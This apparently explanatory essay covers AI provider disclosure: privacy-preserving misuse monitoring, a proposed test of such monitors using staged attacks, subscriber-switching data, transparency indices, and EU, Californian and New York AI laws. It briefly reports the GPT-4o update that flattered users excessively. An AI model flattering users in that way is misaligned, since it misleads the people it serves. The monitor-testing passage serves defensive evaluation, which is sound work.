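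Anthropic answered with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with security chiefs from large banks. The system still requires 30 days of logs, but the customer can store them in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is letting some eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. If the software raises an alarm, the customer's own staff review the text, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

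That should work well against a rogue employee or a hacker using a stolen login, because the bank wants to catch them too. It would be useless if the customer itself were the attacker, and Anthropic would have to rely on the automated alarm and its earlier checks on the customer. Keeping what customers write private therefore makes it more important to know who they are.

Both designs suit hacking better than threats of violence. A program can recognise the pattern of a break-in, but OpenAI's reviewers couldn't have learned from a label such as "violence" whether the Tumbler Ridge user was planning or pretending, so somebody had to read the chats. Ordinary subscribers don't get these protections anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the scheme leaves out the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, where people discuss some of their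 most private problems.

#### What a fair test would measure

When the two companies presented these systems, neither had explained in detail how its software would examine text that its staff couldn't see, and neither had published an independent audit. To find out how much detection the privacy costs, testers could hide staged attacks in ordinary traffic, each spread over dozens of requests, and run three kinds of monitoring on them:

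- software that checks each request alone, as OpenAI's zero-retention safeguards did before the new system
- the private system
- software and staff with access to the full logs

If full access caught 90% of the attacks and the private system 80%, testers would need to try about 200 attacks on each system to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They should report how long each system took to raise the alarm and how many innocent customers it flagged for every attack it caught. They should also include attacks by the customer itself as well as by intruders.

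Testers would also have to measure how much the labels reveal about a customer's work. A label that names one of 16 kinds of activity carries at most four bits of information (2^4 = 16), far too little to reconstruct a prompt. But it could still reveal that a certain drug company has begun working on a certain kind of virus. An auditor should therefore inspect the software to confirm that it sends only the labels and that their timing conveys nothing more. The auditor should also test whether someone who sees a month of labels can guess what the customer is working on.

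## Is market pressure enough, or does disclosure need law?

An auditor can inspect a provider's monitoring software only if the provider agrees or the law requires access. The same is true of most of the evidence customers lack, such as when a system prompt last changed. The argument for leaving disclosure to the market is that a subscriber who distrusts one provider can cancel in a minute and pay a rival the same $20.

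### How readily customers leave

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used anonymised card records to study how Americans pay for AI. The records cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026, including payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which the researchers identified. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, explains that the main analysis counts only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the card was probably their main one. This leaves 82 million people.

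In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for at least one of the four providers' services, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers were on plans costing $30 a month or less. Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of customers were still subscribed a year later. Switching rose around major model releases. People who valued one provider's product tended to value the others' too.

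CBS News reports data from the bank PNC that are closer to the previous figures than they sound. PNC found that about 2% of households pay for AI and that subscriptions are "getting stickier", lasting seven months on average. That average implies that roughly one customer in seven leaves each month, so only 16% remain after a year. PNC's average may include subscriptions that are still running, in which case the true figure is higher. By comparison, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) cites a survey in which the typical business software company kept 91% of its existing customers' revenue over a year, though a business finds it much harder to change software than a person does to change chatbots.

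A provider that annoys its subscribers can lose a lot of revenue. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and about 20% of Anthropic's. They conclude that competition will hold prices down unless one company's models become much better than the rest.

It's less clear that competition will make the services safer. Card records show that someone stopped paying but not why, so a customer who left because a model gave dangerous advice looks the same as one who ran out of money. The records also leave out free users and business contracts. If customers move when a rival launches a better model, easy switching discourages caution, because a provider that delays a launch for another month of safety tests may lose some of them.

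Customers who pay for several services can best notice when one gets worse, because they can put the same question to two models. Lisa quotes a lawyer, Jonathan Gropper, who says that advanced users hold several subscriptions and switch between models according to their strengths. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services was common but had become less so as the models improved, so a smaller share of paying customers may now be able to compare them this way.

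### Customers can punish only what they discover

Several quick reversals support the case for relying on market pressure. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested. It also cancelled a planned cut to its Pro allowance, and Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden limits visible a day after launch. In all three cases, customers knew what to complain about, but they knew about Fable 5's limits only because Anthropic had described them in its system card. Claude Code's users, by contrast, complained for weeks without knowing which of three changes had caused the trouble.

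A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a provider earns a margin of $10 a month from each subscriber and can save another $1 by quietly lowering quality. The cut pays if:

share who find out × share of those who then leave < saving ÷ (margin + saving)

The right-hand side is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Suppose 15% of the customers who learn of the cut would cancel. If everyone learns of it, the provider loses 15% of its subscribers, and its monthly margin per 100 original subscribers falls from $1,000 to $935. If only a third learn of it, the provider loses 5% and the margin rises to $1,045. The cut stops being profitable once about 61% of customers find out. A duty to disclose changes could therefore alter a provider's decision without banning anything, but only if most affected customers learn of the change.

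Even customers who find out may not get round to leaving. *Selling Subscriptions* (2025), which covers other kinds of subscriptions, estimates that inattention or the trouble of switching roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average, compared with what the same initial subscribers would otherwise pay. AI customers seem less passive, since most leave within a year. Still, neither providers nor regulators can assume that everyone who stays is content.

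### What companies publish by choice

Providers already publish a good deal that no customer could find out alone:

| Document | What a customer can learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results, risks and safeguards at launch | Later changes to the software around the model |
| Behaviour specification | How the developer wants the model to behave | Whether it behaves that way |
| System prompt | The provider's standing instructions | Not all providers publish it |
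| Release notes | New models and features, with dates | Changes the company thinks too small to mention |
| Post-mortem | What caused a failure and how long it lasted | Failures the company hasn't found or admitted |

By February 2025, OpenAI's published behaviour specification, the Model Spec, told the company's models not to be sycophantic. Two months later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. The document didn't prevent the mistake, but it gave users a standard to hold the company to and made it hard for OpenAI to defend the flattery as a matter of taste. Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude.

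Post-mortems are often the most informative of the five, because engineers explain what went wrong inside the company. Anthropic's post-mortem on Claude Code gave dates, causes and a measured loss of quality. But a company writes one after the harm, usually once complaints are hard to ignore, and it can stop writing them at any time.

#### Scoring companies on disclosure

Since 2023 a group of researchers, mostly at American universities, has scored AI developers on how much they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) spent a year on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, contacting 23 companies and scoring 13 of them on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of the indicators, 34 cover the data, labour and computing that went into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

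Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent that often found documents they had missed. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the latest average isn't directly comparable with the 2024 one, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several of the others stricter.

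Part of the decline seems real. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Only about five of the indicators directly concern unannounced changes to a service. They cover whether the company has a policy on model versions, keeps a change log, states the quantization of the model it serves, publishes a system prompt and lets users see the model's intermediate reasoning. A company that did none of this would lose five points, the same number it could lose for not disclosing its water use, its organisation chart and three other matters of little interest to a subscriber.

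A high score also doesn't mean that a company's products are safe. Researchers award the point for publishing a risk test whatever the results, so a careful company that discloses little can score below a careless one that discloses a lot. The index is still useful because it measures whether outsiders have the material to judge safety.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher on transparency. One likely reason is that a business customer such as a bank can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, while a subscriber can only accept the terms or go elsewhere. Wan and colleagues also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies are most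 secretive about, including training data.

Readers also want different kinds of information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (2026) asks people choosing a model for a chatbot to rank features that help with a particular answer, such as sources and stated confidence, alongside information about the model, such as its training data and comparative tests. The index deals almost entirely with information about the model. A patient reading about a drug may find a link to the evidence more useful than any system card.

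### What the new AI laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the widest disclosure duties. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* describes it as four obligations. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Businesses that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features must tell the people affected. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text on a matter of public interest, must generally label it.

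These duties began on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers had just postponed several other parts of the Act, but in Article 50 they moved only one date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generative systems on sale before 2 August until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply from that day.

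A voluntary code sets out practical ways to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies have a reason to sign it, because the Commission promises in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) that regulators will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code.

The amended Act also gives the EU's AI Office power to demand access to certain systems, order companies to keep documents and appoint independent auditors. It can fine companies for breaking the rules and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if they refuse to cooperate. Voluntary disclosure carries no such powers, so a company that publishes a system card doesn't have to answer questions about it.

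California addresses these concerns in separate laws. One of them, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release or substantially modify a frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Customers don't see these incident reports, though the state will publish anonymised summaries.

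SB 942 covers synthetic images, video and audio from services with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment set its start date as 2 August 2026. Providers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in each file that gives, where feasible, the provider's name, the date and the version of the system that made it. The law does not cover text, so someone who asks the same provider's chatbot about chest pain has no right under the law to know which version answered.

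SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish their procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Users known to be under 18 also get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. A person harmed by a violation can sue.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

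| Law | Main concern | What a customer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Deception and synthetic media | That a chatbot is AI, or that content is synthetic |
| SB 53 | Frontier risk | The developer's safety plans and a report on each new frontier model |
| SB 942 | Synthetic media | Whether a file came from a provider's system, and which version |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | That the companion is AI, and how the service handles a crisis |
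| RAISE Act | Frontier risk | The developer's safety plans |

None of these laws requires a provider to tell subscribers that it has lowered the default reasoning effort, edited the system prompt or stored the same model at lower precision. SB 53 comes closest, because it requires a company that substantially modifies a frontier model to publish a new report. But the three changes that made Claude Code worse did not alter the model's parameters, so they would probably not have counted as substantial modifications. The flattering GPT-4o update did change the model, but OpenAI would have had no reason to mention flattery in a report on catastrophic risk.

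An older European law fits the problem better. The 2019 Digital Content Directive covers digital services supplied over time. If a company wants to make a change that isn't needed to keep the service as promised, the contract must give a valid reason for it, the change must cost the consumer nothing extra, and the company must inform the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must give advance notice, and the consumer can normally cancel without charge within 30 days.

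On its face, that covers a European subscriber whose provider silently switches to a weaker model. It is hard to reconcile with the contracts that Pandit and colleagues examined, in which providers reserved the right to change the service without notice. But someone would have to show that the change was more than minor, and a provider could argue that it made the service faster. They would also have to discover the change first, a difficulty the directive was meant to remove.

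### The case against Microsoft

General consumer law forbids companies to mislead customers, and it already applies to AI services. In the most relevant case, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how it added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel.

Microsoft had raised the annual price of its Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and its Family plan from A$139 to A$179. According to the ACCC, it told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but customers saw it only after they began to cancel. The ACCC asked the Federal Court for penalties and compensation. The following month, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan.

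If all 2.7 million customers had paid the increase for one year, Microsoft would have collected between A$108 million and A$135 million more. That shows why a company might be slow to advertise the cheaper choice, though it doesn't measure the harm, because some customers wanted Copilot.

The ACCC's claim is about what Microsoft left out, so it is a closer parallel to a silent change than a false advertising case would be. It was also unusually easy to prove, because investigators could read the emails Microsoft had sent and click through the cancellation pages. A regulator that suspected a provider of quietly reducing reasoning effort would need the provider's internal records.

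Cases about false claims are more common. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer, and the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. An order finalized in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Italy's competition authority investigated DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its answers could be false, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings.

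Enforcement against false safety claims can, on its own, discourage disclosure, because regulators can disprove detailed claims about safeguards more easily than vague assurances. The Grok lawsuits, for example, rely partly on what the companies had said about safety. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a provider to disclose less. Requiring every provider to disclose the same few facts would remove the advantage of withholding them.

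### Regulators who ask the questions

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can require companies to answer specific questions. In October 2025 it sent notices to four companion apps: Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports how the apps had protected children over the previous three months.

None of the four services had a robust way to check users' ages. Three didn't direct users to help when their messages showed signs of self-harm. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. A company would probably not disclose these facts voluntarily, and an ordinary user could not have discovered most of them.

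The answers also show why a regulator should choose the definitions. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm and Nomi confirmed two, but this doesn't show that Nomi is safer. Nomi may have had far fewer users, or users who didn't report problems. Chub AI had no figure for self-harm because its rules didn't mention the subject. If companies published only the numbers they already collected, those that gave a problem the least attention could look the best.

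After the notices, Character.AI restricted open-ended chat, and Nomi worked on age checks and on detecting self-harm material. Chai restricted free access to its companions and began redirecting some dangerous requests. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. The notices probably contributed to these changes, but they may not be the only cause, since Character.AI also faced lawsuits in the United States. Chub AI's withdrawal protected Australian children from a service with poor safeguards, but it also took the service away from adults who had done nothing wrong.

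IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has asked chatbot companies in voluntary guidelines to publish an "info card", which it compares to the label on a medicine. The card covers what the chatbot can be used for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem. Each of these topics should include at least one specific statement that a user can act on, so "We take safety seriously" would not be enough.

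IMDA also says a company should consider updating the card when, for example, it switches to a model that significantly alters the chatbot's reasoning or its answers on sensitive topics, or makes a change that causes the chatbot's filters to intervene much more or much less. Minor upgrades and infrastructure changes may not need an update if they don't affect behaviour. The guidelines also suggest naming the underlying model. If Cursor had done this, its customers would have known about Kimi.

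This is the closest any of these schemes comes to giving notice of silent changes, but the company decides which changes are significant. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so it would probably have left the card unchanged. Anthropic's bug began as an attempt to make old sessions cheaper to resume, which an engineer would naturally treat as an infrastructure change. A better trigger would be a measured change, such as a drop in scores of more than a set amount on a fixed group of tests, regardless of what the company expected.

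### Would anybody read it, and who would pay?

Disclosure can work without reaching every customer directly. Most people won't read an info card, and IMDA accepts that consumers rarely read terms of service either. But the people who did read Fable's long system card started a public argument about its hidden limits within hours. Journalists, rival companies and comparison sites can do the same with a change log, especially if every provider uses the same format.

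Market pressure works best when the news is easy to pass on, such as "Claude Code now thinks less by default", and works badly when the news is a table of error rates that needs an expert to interpret. The laboratory experiment on credence goods also suggested that knowing what changed does little to help someone who can't judge the result.

Cost is a stronger objection. A safety report that costs $200,000 a year to prepare would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million, but less than 0.001% of OpenAI's. A heavy duty could leave customers with fewer providers to switch to, which would weaken the market pressure that disclosure is supposed to support. The recent European amendments extended some of the relief for small firms to medium-sized ones. They also softened a duty to train staff about AI, partly because that duty burdened smaller companies most. SB 53 and the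 RAISE Act apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

But a small company can do serious harm. A law that exempted small firms from everything would have missed the two companion apps with no safety staff. It makes more sense to exempt small firms only from the expensive duties. Any provider can keep a dated list of changes to its models, prompts and default settings, because its engineers need one anyway. Only large companies should have to pay for audits and long risk reports.

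Disclosure can also help attackers, and IMDA warns against revealing sensitive system details or vulnerabilities. That risk may justify keeping a classifier's exact triggers secret, but not the date reasoning effort changed, since an attacker learns almost nothing from the date. SB 53 allows companies to redact material for security reasons if they explain the redaction and keep the full version, so a regulator can later examine what the public couldn't see.

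Requiring advance notice of every change would create a different danger, because it would delay urgent safety fixes. When OpenAI discovered the flattery problem, it edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night. Making it wait 30 days would have helped nobody. A sensible rule would let providers make urgent safety fixes at once and announce them within a day or two, and would require advance notice only for changes such as removing a model that people have built their work around.

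A narrow legal duty to publish a change log seems worth having. Market pressure already pushes providers to fix faults that customers can see, and a change log would extend that pressure to faults they would otherwise miss. It would not replace the frontier laws, because subscribers have little reason to cancel over a risk that falls mainly on strangers.

### Comparing services before and after a duty begins

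Researchers could use the deadline of 2 December 2026 to measure the effect of a disclosure law. They could collect images from older services sold in the EU in the autumn and again in the new year, and check how many carry a machine-readable mark. They would also need to check similar services not sold in the EU, because companies everywhere may be adding marks for their own reasons. If the share of marked images rose from 40% to 90% among the EU services and from 40% to 50% among the others, the law's effect would be about 40 percentage points, the difference between the two rises.

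Even this may understate the effect if companies marked images early to prepare, or did so worldwide to avoid running two systems. The RAISE Act will be harder to study because most of the companies it covers already publish frameworks under SB 53. Seeing no change in January 2027 therefore wouldn't show that such laws are useless.

If a government required change logs, testers could run the same tasks every week on services covered and not covered by the law, starting several months before the requirement took effect. Each time a service's behaviour shifted, they would check whether the provider had announced a change. If the share of announced shifts rose from 30% to 60%, about 42 detected shifts before the requirement and as many after it would give testers a good chance of confirming the increase.

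More announcements would not be enough to justify the law. Researchers should also measure how long faults last (Claude Code's bug lasted 15 days) and whether providers delay useful fixes to avoid the paperwork. Card records like those of Egan and colleagues could show whether more customers cancel after a provider logs a drop in quality than after a similar drop that nobody announced. If cancellations are no higher, a survey of the customers who stayed could show whether they hadn't heard about the drop or didn't mind it.
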